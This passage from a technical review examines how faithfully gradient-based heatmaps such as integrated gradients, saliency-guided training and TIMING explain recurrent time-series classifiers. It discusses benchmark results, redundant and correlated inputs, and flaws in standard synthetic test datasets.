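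In the benchmark, the methods whose selected cells reduced accuracy fastest when overwritten also usually had the lowest precision and recall. Ismail and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust the drop in accuracy, but it could equally be a reason to distrust the marked cells. Replacing independent noise with more independent noise should barely reduce accuracy, so a steep drop suggests that the heatmap found some cells the network depended on.

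### Training the network to ignore low-gradient inputs

The 2021 follow-up changes how the network learns. During training it computes the gradient for each example, makes a copy $\tilde X$ in which random values replace the inputs with the lowest gradients, and penalises any difference between the two outputs:

$$\text{loss} = \mathcal L\big(f(X), y\big) + \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde X)\big).$$

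The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second measures how far apart the two sets of class probabilities are, and $\lambda$ is 1 in all experiments. The method, saliency-guided training, increased the time for each pass through a set of photographs from 24 to 75 seconds.

The LSTMs were 99–100% accurate with either kind of training. The table shows their average results over the ten datasets, minus the results of randomly shuffled scores.

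| LSTM heatmap | Precision, ordinary | Precision, guided | Recall, ordinary | Recall, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.113 | −0.119 | −0.017 | 0.019 |
| IG | −0.083 | −0.024 | 0.062 | 0.121 |
| DeepLIFT | −0.097 | −0.108 | 0.047 | 0.089 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.110 | −0.097 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients (IG) gained the most from the change in training. Its precision rose on nine of the ten datasets, but all four precision averages stayed below chance. Changing the network had a larger effect than changing the training, since IG's precision for an LSTM with input-cell attention was 0.188 above chance with ordinary training.

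Ismail and colleagues also repeated the test with early, middle and late blocks. They report that guided training removed the LSTM's bias towards late steps. As in the 2019 study, the comparison is fair only if the ordinary LSTM had learned to use the early block.

Guided training can make the choice among redundant inputs more arbitrary. In the linear network with two equal inputs and weights (0.7, 0.3), the method overwrites the second input because its weight is lower. There are no class probabilities, so the penalty is the squared difference between the outputs for the original and overwritten inputs. This penalty shrinks the second weight until the weights reach (1, 0). If the second weight starts slightly larger than the first, the network ends at (0, 1) instead. Both heatmaps are clean and faithful, but the random starting weights determine which input is highlighted.

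### TIMING: integrating with part of the sequence in place

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, tested IG and a new variant of it, mainly on GRUs with one layer. They object that IG from a baseline of zeros scales the whole sequence up together, so its path runs through unfamiliar inputs and never shows what happens when one part of a sequence changes and another doesn't. TIMING keeps randomly chosen segments at their real values and scales only the rest. If $M$ is 1 for the inputs that it scales and 0 for those it keeps, the score is

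$$x_i\int_0^1 \mathbb E_M\!\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\alpha\,M\odot x + (1-M)\odot x\big)\;\middle|\; M_i = 1\right]d\alpha,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the sequences entry by entry.

The latching network shows how TIMING affects the scores of redundant inputs. At (1, 1, 1), IG gives each input ⅓. If either of the other inputs stays at 1, the output is already 1 and the gradient is zero. If TIMING scales each of the other inputs with probability ½, both vary in only a quarter of cases, and the score drops to 1/12. TIMING therefore moves IG towards a test that replaces one input at a time, and it partly shares that test's failure to credit redundant inputs. The three scores add up to ¼ instead of 1, which is consistent with the TIMING paper's statement that the method gives up completeness.

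They also propose a replacement test. It removes inputs one by one in order of their absolute scores and adds up the size of every change in the output, so that rises and falls don't cancel. They support it with results from hospital records, which the GRU uses to predict whether a patient will die. When they removed the top 10% of inputs by absolute IG score, 97.4% of predictions stayed the same, compared with only 85.5% when they ranked the inputs by signed score. The same IG scores can therefore look mediocre or excellent under the older test, depending on how the inputs are ranked.

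The table gives total change in output after removing 10% of the inputs and replacing them with zeros, so higher is better.

| Data | IG | TIMING |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 0.549 | 0.597 |
| Body movements | 0.573 | 0.602 |
| Boiler faults | 0.752 | 1.578 |
| Epilepsy recordings | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| Wafer faults | 0.500 | 0.674 |
| Freezer power use | 0.405 | 0.409 |

The freezer result is a tie, since both standard errors are about 0.11. A large total shows only that the GRU's output changed a lot on altered sequences, some of which could not occur. The paper also warns that alternating between positive and negative inputs can inflate the total.

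Jang and colleagues reject the inputs that generated the label as ground truth because, as the three linear networks illustrate, a model may not use them. On their artificial Switch-Feature data, ContraLSP, a method that learns a mask, identified those inputs better than IG, with a precision of 0.970 and a recall of 0.851 compared with 0.918 and 0.433. But removing ContraLSP's top inputs changed the GRU's output by only 0.158, compared with 0.196 for IG and 0.208 for TIMING.

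### Correlated channels in the standard test data

Tests of time-series heatmaps often use Switch-Feature and a related dataset called State, which go back to *What went wrong and when?* (2020). In State, a hidden state selects which of two channels determines the label at each step. Within a state, the noise in these channels looks almost independent, since the largest covariance between channels is 0.01 and each channel has a variance of 0.8. However, both channels shift by 2 when the state changes, which gives them an overall correlation of about 0.31 under the transition probabilities that Jang and colleagues print. A similar calculation for Switch-Feature gives a correlation of about −0.5 between the first and third channels.

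This correlation again makes the ground truth incomplete, because the ground truth marks only the channel that determines the label. The network first has to infer the hidden state, and the other channels help with that, so a faithful heatmap should give them some score. Oddly, under the printed probabilities for State, the next state doesn't depend on the current one. Earlier steps therefore carry no information about the current label, and a GRU needs no memory to solve the task.

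*What went wrong and when?* also deals with correlation by grouping correlated measurements in the hospital records and scoring each group as a whole. One group contains heart rate and the two blood pressures. For the four groups, AUROC (the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor) dropped by only 0.004 to 0.007, which suggests that other measurements can substitute for a whole group.

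On four artificial datasets, *TimeSliver* (2026) reports average areas under the precision–recall curve of 0.59, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.73 for IG. IG's results on the last dataset varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.34. The paper's other test masks all but the top-ranked time points and retrains the model on what remains. A redundant input that the first network ignored would score well on this test, because the retrained network can learn to use it. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a Python package, makes evaluations against artificial ground truth easier to repeat, but it does not establish whether a network uses the marked inputs.

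None of these studies varies only the correlation between inputs, and it is unclear whether anyone has done so with a trained recurrent network. Gjølbye and colleagues came close with images by changing the noise and keeping the signal the same.

One could adapt the block data by making a share $\rho$ of the noise variance common to all informative cells. As $\rho$ goes from 0 to 1, the correlation between two cells would rise from ½ to 1, and each cell alone would still identify the class in 84.1% of examples. The best possible accuracy with all nine cells would fall from 99.9% at $\rho = 0$ to 91.0% at $\rho = 0.5$ and 84.1% at $\rho = 1$, because more correlated cells carry less information in total. An experimenter who varies the correlation can therefore hold either the signal in each cell or the difficulty of the task constant, but not both.
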